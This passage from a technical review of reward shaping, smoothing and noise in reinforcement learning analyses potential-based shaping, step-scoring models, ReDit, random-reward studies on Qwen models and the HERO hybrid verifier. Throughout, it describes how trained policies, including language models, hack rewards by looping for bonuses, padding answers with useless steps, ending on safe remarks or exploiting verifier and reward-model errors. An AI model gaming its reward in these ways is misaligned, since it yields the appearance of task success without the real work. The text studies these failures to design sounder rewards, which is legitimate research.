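If the final potential is zero, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the policy does. As Klassen points out, this shifts every policy's expected reward from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. The shaped reward is therefore equivalent to the exact one in the sense of Skalse and colleagues' theorem, which is the exception that the opening section left open, so the pair is unhackable.

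Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus that depends on the transition can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know enough about the task to rule this out.

The guarantee holds for any potential, even a useless one, but the speed of learning depends on a good choice. The ideal potential is the expected reward of the best policy from each state, which in practice has to be roughly estimated. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid, losing 1 reward per step, and its moves succeed 80% of the time. The potential is minus the approximate number of steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another, the agent has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rises with each flag. A misleading potential can still slow training by steering exploration in the wrong direction.

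The discount in the bonus must match the one the trainer applies to rewards. Suppose the trainer discounts by 0.99 per step but gives the plain change in potential as the bonus. A step closer followed by a step back then earns $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, and 50 such loops earn about 0.3. That is small compared with a goal reward of 10, but it means the policy can again gain reward by moving back and forth.

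### The potential at the end of an episode

The term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where the episode ends, which the policy influences. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the policy gets 1,000 for the first and 110 for the second, so shaping makes the ending with no reward the better choice. The same happens with any discount factor above about 0.1.

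Setting the final state's potential to zero fixes this, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the policy has built up, or adds back whatever it has lost. Grześ had earlier suggested an obvious fix, giving no bonus on the last step, but it fails because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier.

Episodes that stop at a time limit need the same treatment, even though the resulting bonuses can look wrong. Suppose the walker spends all 100 steps looping and ends where it started, 10 steps from the goal. With the final potential set to zero, it gets 10 in bonuses despite making no progress. This is correct because a walker that goes straight to the goal gets the same 10 in bonuses plus 10 for arriving, so the gap between them is still 10, as it was before shaping. If the designer leaves the final potential at its real value, the looping walker gets 0 and one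 that stops a step short of the goal gets 9, which is partial credit for ending nearby.

A state that ends one episode may occur in the middle of another, and Grześ notes that it can keep its ordinary potential there.

### A potential that changes during training

The 1999 proof assumes a fixed potential, but many recent methods learn the potential while the policy trains. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, write that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential updates along with the policy. By contrast, Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, write that the guarantee still holds.

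Both rely on older theory, and Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, settle the matter. They let the potential depend on time and define the bonus as

$$F(s, t, s', t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

where $t$ is the time at which the agent arrived in $s$ and $t'$ the time at which it arrived in $s'$. Each state's potential then enters the sum twice with the same value, so the terms cancel as before and only the starting potential remains. The potential doesn't have to settle down. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the result with a random one that never did.

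A careless implementation can break the cancellation. Suppose a state has a potential of 5 when the agent arrives, and an update raises it to 8 before the agent leaves. The step in added 5, so the step out has to subtract 5. If the program subtracts the current value of 8 instead, the episode's total falls by 3, and a policy can learn to avoid or seek out such states. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that the original theorem doesn't cover potentials that change during learning, but Müller and Kudenko are also right that a guarantee exists, provided the program subtracts the same value it added.

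Müller and Kudenko use another valid method. They store past steps for reuse, and after each update to the potential they recompute all the stored bonuses with the new version, so that both potential values in each bonus come from the same version. For language models, it is enough to score each answer from beginning to end with one version of the potential. This takes some care in systems that update the models while long answers are still being generated.

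Letting the potential depend on the action as well as the state is riskier. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) examined a published method that learns such a potential from a person's advice, for example that moving right or down is good. The method can change which policy is best, although its inventors had claimed that starting the potential at zero prevents this. The term left over after cancellation is the potential of the current state and action at the current time. Once learning has begun, this term is no longer zero and differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best. Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw in experiments and derived a correction, but with the correction, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. It biases the policy's choices towards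 the advice at first and gradually reduces the bias to zero.

### Bonuses without the guarantee

Many progress rewards still don't take the potential-based form. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write bonuses for small grid worlds, with tasks such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. One of the two most common faults was "reward flooding", in which the agent collects bonuses without completing the task. On two easier tasks, the model's first reward did worse than no shaping. The success rate fell from 64% to 38% on a task that involved avoiding lava, and from 99.8% to 85% on a small key-and-door task.

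On a larger key-and-door task, the result was the opposite. Agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% after the language model revised its bonuses in response to short trial runs. A bonus without a guarantee can therefore help when agents learn almost nothing from the exact reward alone. The evidence that the revisions themselves caused the improvement is weaker. When the language model got equally detailed instructions for its first attempt, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revising.

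Wang and colleagues distinguish bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly from those it can collect only once per episode. The once-per-episode limit prevents loops, but the bonus can still change which policy is best. A policy that always picks up the key and stops there can receive more reward than one that occasionally reaches the goal, as can happen with credit for a finished but wrong answer.

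### Why the guarantee does little for whole answers

A language model's answer is also a sequence of steps. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each new token or line of reasoning is an action. Standard group-relative training, however, gives each answer one total reward and compares it with the other totals in its group. Without a discount, shaping changes that total to

$$R(y) + \Phi(\text{finished answer}) - \Phi(\text{prompt})$$

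If the final potential is zero, every answer in the group gets the same extra amount, $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$. Subtracting the group's mean removes it, and the standard deviation doesn't change. The advantages are therefore the same as before shaping, and they are still all zero in a group whose answers all earned the same reward.

If the final potential isn't zero, the totals differ by an extra term, which is ordinary partial credit. In the date-sorting task, a potential equal to the share of tests passed, $k/10$, would turn the pass/fail reward $R$ into $R + k/10$. This reward is open to the hacks described in the previous section, even though the extra term comes from a potential.

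So shaping can help only if the trainer credits individual steps. The simplest way is to credit each step with the rewards that come after it. From step $t$ onwards, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so the credit becomes $R(y) - \Phi(s_t)$. Since $\Phi(s_t)$ doesn't depend on what the policy does next, it acts only as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. A policy that never succeeds still gets no useful direction on average.

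The gain is larger for methods with a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict future rewards, because training can use its predictions before the outcome arrives. Devlin and Kudenko cite an earlier proof that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as starting a simple learner's value estimates at that potential.

A trainer can also credit each step only with its own change in potential, ignoring later rewards. This provides a training signal even when every answer fails, but the guarantee for potential-based shaping no longer applies, because it depends on total reward. For example, a proof step that solves three easy subgoals but leaves an impossible one may earn a lot of credit.

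This short-sighted credit points in the right direction for one potential, the policy's true chance of succeeding from the current text. The change in that chance is the step's advantage. Prakash and Buvanesh's step scores were rough estimates of this chance, so they don't help where every estimate is zero.

### Scores that a policy can pad

An option that takes fewer resources is a *step-scoring model*, a network that rates each step of a solution, usually by how likely the step is to be correct. If the reward is the sum of these ratings, a policy can raise it by adding steps that are true but useless, such as restating the problem or repeating an earlier line.

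Suppose an honest attempt at a maths problem has five steps, rated 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 whether or not its final answer is right. A padded answer has 20 restatements rated 0.95 each, and a one-line answer has a single restatement. Only a correct final answer earns the exact reward of 1. The table compares four ways of turning the ratings into a reward.

| Reward for the steps | Honest attempt | Padded answer | One-line answer | Success rate at which honesty pays |
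|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ratings | 4.0 | 19.0 | 0.95 | Never |
| Clipped: rating minus 0.7, at most 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | Above 10% |
| Lowest rating in the answer | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Above 35% |
| Differences, with zero potential at both ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |

Clipping gives good steps zero reward and bad steps negative reward, so padding an answer with extra steps no longer raises its score. It also favours answers that risk little, because every substantive step could lower the score. Using the lowest step rating as the score prevents padding too, since an extra step can never raise the minimum. But this favours answers that make only safe statements, because solving a hard problem usually requires at least one doubtful step. With either method, the final reward must be large enough for a real attempt to score higher than a safe non-answer, which is hardest to arrange on prompts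 the policy rarely solves.

Rewarding the difference between successive ratings is potential-based shaping with the latest rating as the potential. It is the only method in the table that never favours a non-answer, because it doesn't change how the attempts' totals compare. Here too, the potential must be set to zero at the end. If the last rating counts instead, the honest attempt earns 0.9 for its steps and the other two earn 0.95, so a policy can gain by ending with a safe remark.

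### Step rewards from a proof checker

In formal mathematics, a trainer can score steps without a learned model. In the proof language Lean, a proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and the checker reports which tactics are valid. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) adds these reports to group-relative training. Every tactic in a complete proof scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error score $d_1$, and those from the error onwards score $d_2$. The trainer subtracts the group's pass rate from each score and adds the result to the advantage of the tactic's first token. The tactic's other tokens get only the usual advantage for the whole proof.

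Kim and Yun gave two 7-billion-parameter provers extra training and tested them on two benchmarks, with 32 and 64 attempts per problem. Seven of the eight scores rose, by 0.6 to 2.5 points, and one fell by 0.1. The largest gain was from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F. These figures compare each model with itself before the extra training, so part of the gain may come from ordinary reinforcement learning. Kim and Yun report that training with tactic scores also beat training on the final result alone in most settings.

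Kim and Yun interpret the method as an approximation of potential-based shaping, with the chance of completing the proof as the potential. The approximation is loose because Lean checks only that a tactic is valid, not whether it brings the proof closer to completion, and every valid tactic before the first error earns the same $d_1$. Whenever $d_1$ is above the group's pass rate, the tactic score makes valid but pointless tactics in a failed proof more likely. The risk is greatest on problems the model never solves, because their pass rate is zero. They also tried crediting each tactic with the rewards that followed it, but this made training unstable.

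### Shaping for length

Zhang and colleagues propose a potential based on how much of an answer remains. Their model reads the text so far and predicts the remaining length on a scale from −1 (a long way to go) to 0 (finished). A token that brings the end closer raises the potential and earns a bonus. They recommend training this model first, then freezing it, and setting the potential to zero at the end of the answer. They describe the scheme only in theory; their experiments use the model to steer language models that are already trained.

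Because of the zero at the end, a 100-token answer and a 10,000-token answer to the same prompt receive the same discounted total in bonuses. Shaping of this kind might help a policy learn which tokens prolong an answer, but it does not favor short answers. A designer who wants shorter answers has to penalize length, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, changes the objective.

Müller and Kudenko's potential for robot tasks shows why the size of a potential matters when it drops to zero at the end. A small model compares pairs of camera images and labels which is closer to the goal, and a second network learns the potential from these labels. Müller and Kudenko cap the potential at 0.9, below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The last step takes back the accumulated potential, so a robot that enters the goal from a state with a potential of 0.9 gets only 0.1. With a cap of 2, the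 same step could give it a reward of -1. The best policy would be the same, but a robot that is still learning would be penalized for reaching the goal.

### Smoothing a reward over time

A designer can also keep the total reward the same but spread it over nearby time steps. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2024) does this for agents that learn a model of their environment, including its rewards, and use the model's predictions to choose or practise actions. Without this smoothing, such models often failed to predict rare rewards. If a reward of 1 arrives at one step and the model predicts it one step late, the squared errors add up to 2. Predicting no reward anywhere gives an error of only 1, so the model learns to leave the reward out.

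DreamSmooth spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before the model trains on it. Lee and colleagues tried a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread, an even spread over nine steps, and a moving average that only delays rewards. In tests with a robot desk, a robot hand and a wheel loader, the Gaussian and even spreads did clearly better than no smoothing, measured by tasks completed or rocks dumped. On the desk, the unsmoothed agent got stuck after the first of three tasks. Smoothing made little difference on standard benchmarks where rewards are easy to predict. In Crafter, a survival game, both spreads did worse than no smoothing, although the model predicted 15 of 19 kinds of reward more accurately with the Gaussian. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model also predicted more rewards that never came.

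Lee and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves the best policy unchanged if it uses only past rewards, as the moving average does. The proof treats smoothing as potential-based shaping. In effect, the potential is minus the reward the agent has earned but not yet received, so the state has to include the history of earlier rewards. Grześ's condition also applies here, because a reward earned on the last step of an episode has no later steps in which to be delivered. With the setting they used for most tasks, the moving average delivers 70% of such a reward and loses the rest. An agent would then prefer a reward of 0.8 in the middle of an episode to a reward of 1 at the end. Delivering all the remaining reward on the last step fixes this.

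The paper's main text gives no guarantee for the Gaussian, because the smoothed reward at one step depends on what the policy does later. Smoothing can change an episode's total reward when rewards fall near the end, contrary to the argument in an appendix that any smoothing is safe because the total stays the same. The formula fills the missing steps after the end with copies of the last reward. With the even spread over nine steps, a reward on the last step counts 1.67 times and a reward one step earlier counts 0.67 times, so a reward of 1 on the last step adds more to the total than a reward of 2 just before it.

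This hardly matters in long episodes with rewards throughout, like those of the robot desk. It matters more when success ends the episode, as it does in most pass/fail tasks, because every success then falls on the last step. If success is the only reward, smoothing just rescales it. If the designer also penalizes each step or rewards milestones, smoothing changes the balance between those terms and the success reward. Comparing each episode's total reward before and after smoothing will reveal the change.

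## Adding random noise to actions or rewards

A trainer can add random noise to a policy's action before it is scored, or to the score afterwards. Only noise in the action turns a sudden jump in reward into a gradual change, although both methods are described as smoothing.

### Noise in the action

Suppose a policy aims at a point with margin $h$, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ shifts where the action lands. If there is a single threshold, the chance of passing is

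$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi(h/s)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. This is an S-shaped curve, close to a sigmoid with steepness $1.7/s$. With $s = 0.1$, a policy that aims at $h = -0.1$ passes 16% of the time, and one that aims at $h = 0.1$ passes 84% of the time.

A sigmoid of the same steepness also gives about 0.15 to an output at $h = -0.1$, although that output always fails. With action noise, each output still scores 1 or 0, and 16% is the policy's true success rate. Training uses the exact reward, so the policy has no false reward to exploit.

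This holds only while the noise stays in place. Suppose a policy can click a narrow target, which extends 2 pixels either side of its centre and is worth 1, or a wide one, which extends 10 pixels either side and is worth 0.6. If the noise added to each click has a spread of 5 pixels, aiming at the narrow target earns 0.31 on average and aiming at the wide one earns 0.57, so training favours the wide target. If the trainer then switches the noise off, the policy earns 0.6 when it could have earned 1. The narrow target is better only when the spread is below about 2.4 pixels.

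Removing the noise can also bring back the near-miss problem. In the earlier example, policy A always lands at $h = -0.1$, while policy B lands at $h = 0.1$ in 40% of attempts and otherwise fails badly. A passes more often than B once $s$ exceeds about 0.18, but never passes without noise. A designer who plans to deploy a policy without noise should therefore shrink the noise during training and measure the exact reward with the noise off.

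Language models already have action noise because they sample tokens at random. Adding it matters mainly for deterministic policies, such as many robot controllers.

### Soft deterministic policy gradient

The usual way to train such a controller is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). A critic learns to predict the future reward of each action, and the policy moves its action in the direction that raises the prediction. If the reward has jumps, the slope of the critic's predictions can be unreliable. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* shows this in a toy task that rewards only actions in a narrow interval around 0.5, where the standard critic learned an irregular surface with erratic slopes.

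The proposed method, Soft DDPG, trains the critic to predict rewards on the assumption that every later action will include Gaussian noise. It then updates the policy without using the critic's slope. For a single state, the update is

$$\nabla_\theta J_s = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{s^2}\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta\,(\tilde a - \pi_\theta)\,Q_s(\tilde a)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy's chosen action, $\tilde a$ is that action plus noise, and $Q_s$ is the critic's prediction. The trainer tries noisy versions of the action, 50 per update in the experiments, and moves the policy towards the ones that the critic rates highly.

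An appendix shows that the same formula is the ordinary policy gradient of a Gaussian policy centred on $\pi_\theta$. Soft DDPG therefore maximises the exact reward of a noisy policy, as in the clicking example. The paper proves that the values with and without noise differ by an amount proportional to $s$. But the proof assumes that a small change in the action can change the reward only slightly, so it doesn't cover rewards with steps, which the method was designed to handle.

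The experiments compared Soft DDPG with plain DDPG on eleven simulated control tasks, with five runs each, using quantised rewards instead of the usual ones. In Ant, for example, a four-legged robot earned 50 points the first time it passed each of six distances. Soft DDPG had the higher average score on nine of the eleven tasks. In Ant, Soft DDPG scored 272 of a possible 300, against 191 for DDPG, and in Walker2d, which uses a two-legged robot, it scored 80 against 13. Some of the other gains were small compared with the variation between runs. In HalfCheetah, for instance, Soft DDPG scored 1,698 against 1,599, with standard deviations of 224 and 350. In Humanoid, Soft DDPG scored 144 against 580 for DDPG.

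With the usual continuous rewards, plain DDPG did better than Soft DDPG on eight of the eleven tasks. In HalfCheetah, Soft DDPG scored 189 and plain DDPG scored 4,276. The paper attributes Soft DDPG's lower scores to the bias that smoothing introduces. The sampled update is also noisier than the slope it replaces, and the experiments don't separate the effects of bias and noise. They also don't compare Soft DDPG with a standard method that uses a stochastic policy, which would be a natural comparison because Soft DDPG's update is an ordinary policy gradient.

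The noise size $s$ also matters. On Ant, learning collapsed at $s = 0.001$, where the curve is almost a step again, and $s = 0.5$ introduced too much bias. The experiments used $s = 0.2$ throughout.

A higher score did not always mean that the policy had solved the task. In the quantised version of Mountain Car, the car earns 10 points for backing up far enough, 20 for then moving far enough forward and 100 for reaching the goal, and it loses 0.01 points per step. Soft DDPG averaged 19.4 points and DDPG averaged 15.1. A score of 19.4 is consistent with a car that collects the first two bonuses and then spends a long episode without reaching the goal. Adding noise to actions doesn't introduce false rewards, but it also doesn't correct a reward function that gives points for partial progress.

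### Noise in the reward

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, short for "reward dithering", add the noise to the score instead. The method changes group-relative training in one place:

1. The policy samples a group of answers, and the verifier gives each one a score $r_i$.
2. The trainer draws a separate random number $\epsilon_i$ for each answer. It is either uniform between $-a$ and $a$, or Gaussian with the same variance (a standard deviation of $a/\sqrt{3}$).
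3. The trainer computes the advantages from $r_i + \epsilon_i$ instead of $r_i$.

The main experiments used $a = 0.05$ and groups of four answers. The code multiplies the noise by each reward's maximum, so a correct GSM8K answer, worth 2 points, gets noise of up to 0.1 either way. GSM8K answers could also earn smaller rewards for formatting. The table shows accuracy after 9,000 training steps with the better of the two kinds of noise.

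| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with reward noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 84.91% | 89.07% | 90.76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 39% | 48.01% | 52.55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, Geometry3K | 40.43% | 43.10% | 44.67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 73.62% | 74.04% | 76.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 81.05% | 82.12% | 84.92% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 53.68% | 59.14% | 62.07% |
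| Ministral-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 82.34% | 83.70% | 87.23% |

Wei and colleagues also report that adding noise gives accuracy similar to plain GRPO's in about a tenth of the steps. On GSM8K, the run with uniform noise reached 89.16% after 1,000 steps, about the same as plain GRPO's final accuracy after 9,000. On MATH, it reached 50.02% after 1,000 steps. Plain GRPO was already at 47.86% by then and ended at 48.01%, so the MATH comparison is with a run that had almost stopped improving.

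Too much noise removed the benefit. At $a = 0.5$, final GSM8K accuracy was 87.87% with uniform noise, which was lower than plain GRPO, and 88.95% with Gaussian noise, which was about the same as plain GRPO. Noise made little difference when the reward was a reward model's continuous score between 0 and 1. Accuracy was 88.21% without noise, 88.12% with Gaussian noise and 88.63% with uniform noise.

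The results on MATH are stronger evidence than those on GSM8K. The GSM8K test has 1,319 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and a gain of 1.7 points could be chance. The MATH test has 5,003 questions, so a gain of 4.5 points is much harder to attribute to chance. But Wei and colleagues give only one score per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown. They also compared six noise sizes on the GSM8K test questions themselves, which biases the best GSM8K score upward.

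### Why reward noise does not smooth the step

The noise averages to zero for every answer, so a near miss still earns 0 on average and a success still earns 1. The reward as a function of the answer therefore keeps its jump, although Wei and colleagues say the noise turns hard reward boundaries into smoother gradients. The noise smooths only the distribution of scores, which changes from two spikes at 0 and 1 to two narrow humps.

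For the same reason, the noise leaves the average policy gradient unchanged before any normalisation, as Wei and colleagues prove:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y) + \epsilon)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

They rightly present this as a safety property, but it also means the noise carries no information about quality. If the policy never solves a prompt, its average gradient on that prompt is zero with or without the noise.

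When every answer in a group gets the same reward, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges any added noise, however small, just as it enlarges a tiny tie-breaking bonus. Suppose four answers all fail and draw noise of +0.03, +0.01, −0.01 and −0.03. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If one answer had passed and there were no noise, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others would each get −0.58. The squared advantages add up to 4 in both cases, so the random update is about as strong as a real one, but its direction is unrelated to which answers are better.

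Such groups may be common. The Qwen model started at about 85% accuracy on GSM8K. At that average success rate, at least 52% of groups of four contain only right answers or only wrong ones, although differences in formatting may break some of these ties.

Wei and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the speed-up. Razin and colleagues' lower bound on training time falls as reward variance rises, so Wei and colleagues add the variance of the noise to the reward variance. But a lower minimum doesn't mean that training takes less time. The change is also too small to explain the speed-up. At a 1% success rate, the reward variance is 0.0099, and noise with $a = 0.05$ adds about 0.0008, which lowers the minimum by less than 3%. The extra term also doesn't belong in the bound, which concerns differences in reward between answers, because independent noise doesn't change those differences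 on average. The matching upper bound requires a reward that scores some good answer well above the rest, which random noise doesn't provide.

The enlarged random updates don't explain the results well either. They should be about the same size at $a = 0.01$ as at $a = 0.05$, but after 1,000 steps on GSM8K, the runs with $a = 0.01$ reached only about 86% accuracy, the same as plain GRPO, while those with $a = 0.05$ reached 89%. Wei and colleagues also tried the noise with Dr. GRPO, the variant that skips dividing by the standard deviation. The random updates stay tiny there, yet accuracy still rose from 86.13% to 87.69%.

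The null result with the reward model is consistent with the effect depending on flat groups, because continuous scores almost never tie. The other two results don't fit this explanation. Repeated runs would show whether these differences are real. It would also help to add noise only to flat groups in one run and only to mixed groups in another.

### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Another possible explanation is that random updates happen to help certain models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model, with rewards decided by a coin toss. Its accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead added 29.1 points. Random rewards worked even when only one answer in a thousand received one, although the speed of improvement varied. They did little for Llama and OLMo models, and made some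 of them worse.

In theory, rewarding answers by coin toss produces no improvement on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calculates the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers when a verifier makes errors. The gap is proportional to $J$, which is 1 minus the fraction of right answers rejected minus the fraction of wrong answers accepted. For a fair coin, both fractions are 50%, so $J$ and the average gap are zero.

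Shao and colleagues suggest that the improvement comes from clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. Clipping lets a likely token's probability rise by more than an unlikely token's, so random updates may strengthen the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often wrote Python code while reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 35% or less for those without. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to as high as 95.6%.

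Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could fall with it. Shao and colleagues had found no such improvement in their main runs without clipping, but their results varied widely with the random seed.

Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. Without clipping, random rewards raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but the gradients exploded at around step 150 and accuracy fell sharply. They argue that stronger models benefit more because random labels do less damage when most answers are correct. By their formula, the average damage equals the whole signal that correct labels would have given, so their argument could explain why a strong model loses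 less but not why it improves.

Some of the apparent gain may come from memorised test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but made only a marginal difference to its instruction-tuned version. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards activate memorised shortcuts in Qwen.

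In a later result from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), coin-toss rewards raised the held-out accuracy of a partly trained OLMo-2 model from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training "questions" were random tokens, so memorisation of the training prompts can't explain the gain. This worked when the prompt included an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the outcome was sharply different without it. The updates probably made an existing ability easier to use. The cause may differ between models, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

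Random updates of this kind could therefore account for part of ReDit's gain under ordinary GRPO. Wei and colleagues tested four Llama and Mistral models because they knew of the Qwen result. The noise added 2.2 to 3.5 points to ordinary GRPO on these models, more than the 1.7 points on Qwen, so an effect peculiar to Qwen can't fully explain the gain. The later results on other families make a broader random-reward effect harder to rule out, but the Dr. GRPO result counts against it. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random rewards as a control, which for ReDit would mean training each model on noise alone.

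### Reward noise as an error

Other work from 2026 treats noise in rewards as a problem to fix. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested several improved algorithms on training data with 50% noise. None consistently came within 5% of the accuracy that plain GRPO reached on clean data. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often the reward flips between pass and fail, then corrects for it. This raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code.

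These results are consistent with ReDit because its noise is much milder. With noise of up to 0.05, a pass still scores at least 0.95 and a failure at most 0.05, so the noise never ranks a failure above a pass. A wrong answer key can rank an incorrect answer above a correct one, and it repeats this error each time the prompt appears, so the policy can learn the wrong answer.

### Effects on exploitation

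Independent reward noise gives the policy nothing new to exploit. The trainer draws it afresh for every sample, so no kind of answer earns more from it on average. But if the code generated the noise from the answer's text, for example by using a hash of the text as the random seed, the same answer would get the same bonus every time, and the policy could learn to write answers with high bonuses.

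The noise doesn't discourage existing hacks either. A program that fools the verifier still scores about 1, and an incorrect program that doesn't fool it still scores about 0. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a more targeted kind of noise for rewards based on a list of criteria. At each training step, it leaves out a random fraction of the criteria, but keeps at least three and uses the same ones for every answer in a group. This adds the most noise to advantages that depend on a single criterion, and little to those that come from being better on all the criteria. Independent noise affects both kinds equally.

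Flat groups carry a different risk. When every answer fails, the exact reward leaves the policy unchanged, but ReDit reinforces whichever failed answers received the highest noise. These updates average out to zero over many samples, but the experiments with random rewards show that they can still change a model's habits. If one of those habits is a shortcut that the verifier wrongly accepts on other prompts, training could strengthen it. To reduce this risk, a trainer could add noise only to groups whose original scores differ.

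Action noise makes any behaviour that needs precision less rewarding, whether it is a hack or a real solution. A robot that exploits its reward by balancing an object on the exact edge of a sensor will succeed less often when its movements are noisy, and so will a robot that has to thread a needle.

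## Adding a finer score on top of a pass/fail check

Random noise can break a tie between failed answers, but it carries no information about which is better. A reward model's score carries some, but a policy trained on that score alone may learn to exploit its errors. One compromise is to use the verifier to separate passes from failures, and a second score only to rank the answers within each group.

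### Two ranges that stay apart

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, call their version of this idea HERO. The policy writes a group of answers to a maths problem, a rule-based verifier accepts or rejects each one, and a reward model gives each a raw score $s$. HERO then stretches the raw scores to fill one range for rejected answers and another for accepted ones:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,u & \text{rejected} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,u & \text{accepted} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad u = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

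Here $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest raw scores in the same set, so $u$ runs from 0 for the worst answer to about 1 for the best. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The two ranges don't overlap as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1.

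HERO also multiplies every reward in a group by a weight:

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(v - \bar v)}}$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of the group's raw scores and $\bar v$ is its running average. Groups with an unusually wide spread of scores therefore count for more. (The main text gives limits of 0.5 and 2 for the weight, while the appendix gives 0.4 and 3.) Tao and colleagues treat a wide spread as the sign of a hard, informative prompt, but an unreliable reward model can produce one too.

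Before any weighting or normalisation, this reward differs from the exact one by at most 0.05. The $2\varepsilon$ guarantee, which gave no useful bound for a continuous slope, therefore gives a nontrivial one here. If each answer's score were fixed, the policy that maximises this reward would pass at most 10 percentage points less often than the best policy.

That still offers little protection on hard prompts. If one policy always fails with a score of 0.05, and another scores 1 when it passes and −0.05 when it fails, the first has the higher average score whenever the second passes less than 9.5% of the time. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$, this break-even pass rate rises to 33%.

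### What each checker gets wrong

Tao and colleagues compared checkers on 750 answers to 250 problems whose answers are hard to verify by rule.

| Checker | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: math_reward | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Rules: Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| Rules: math_verify in verl | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
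| Reward model, pass mark of 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, pass mark of 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they can reject a right one because of its format, such as a list in a different order. With a low threshold, the reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepts most right answers but also nearly half the wrong ones. With a high threshold, it accepts fewer right answers and more wrong ones than the best set of rules.

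When the policy was trained on hard-to-verify problems using the reward model alone, its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, but its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and effectively zero by step 150. Accuracy did not collapse this way on problems with easily checked answers.

### How much HERO improved accuracy

In the main experiment, Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 easily checked problems, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They tested it on four sets of easily checked problems and two sets of hard-to-check problems. For the hard-to-check sets, GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer.

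| Reward used in training | Easily checked tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Rule-based verifier only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a pass/fail verifier | 58.1% | 62.5% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

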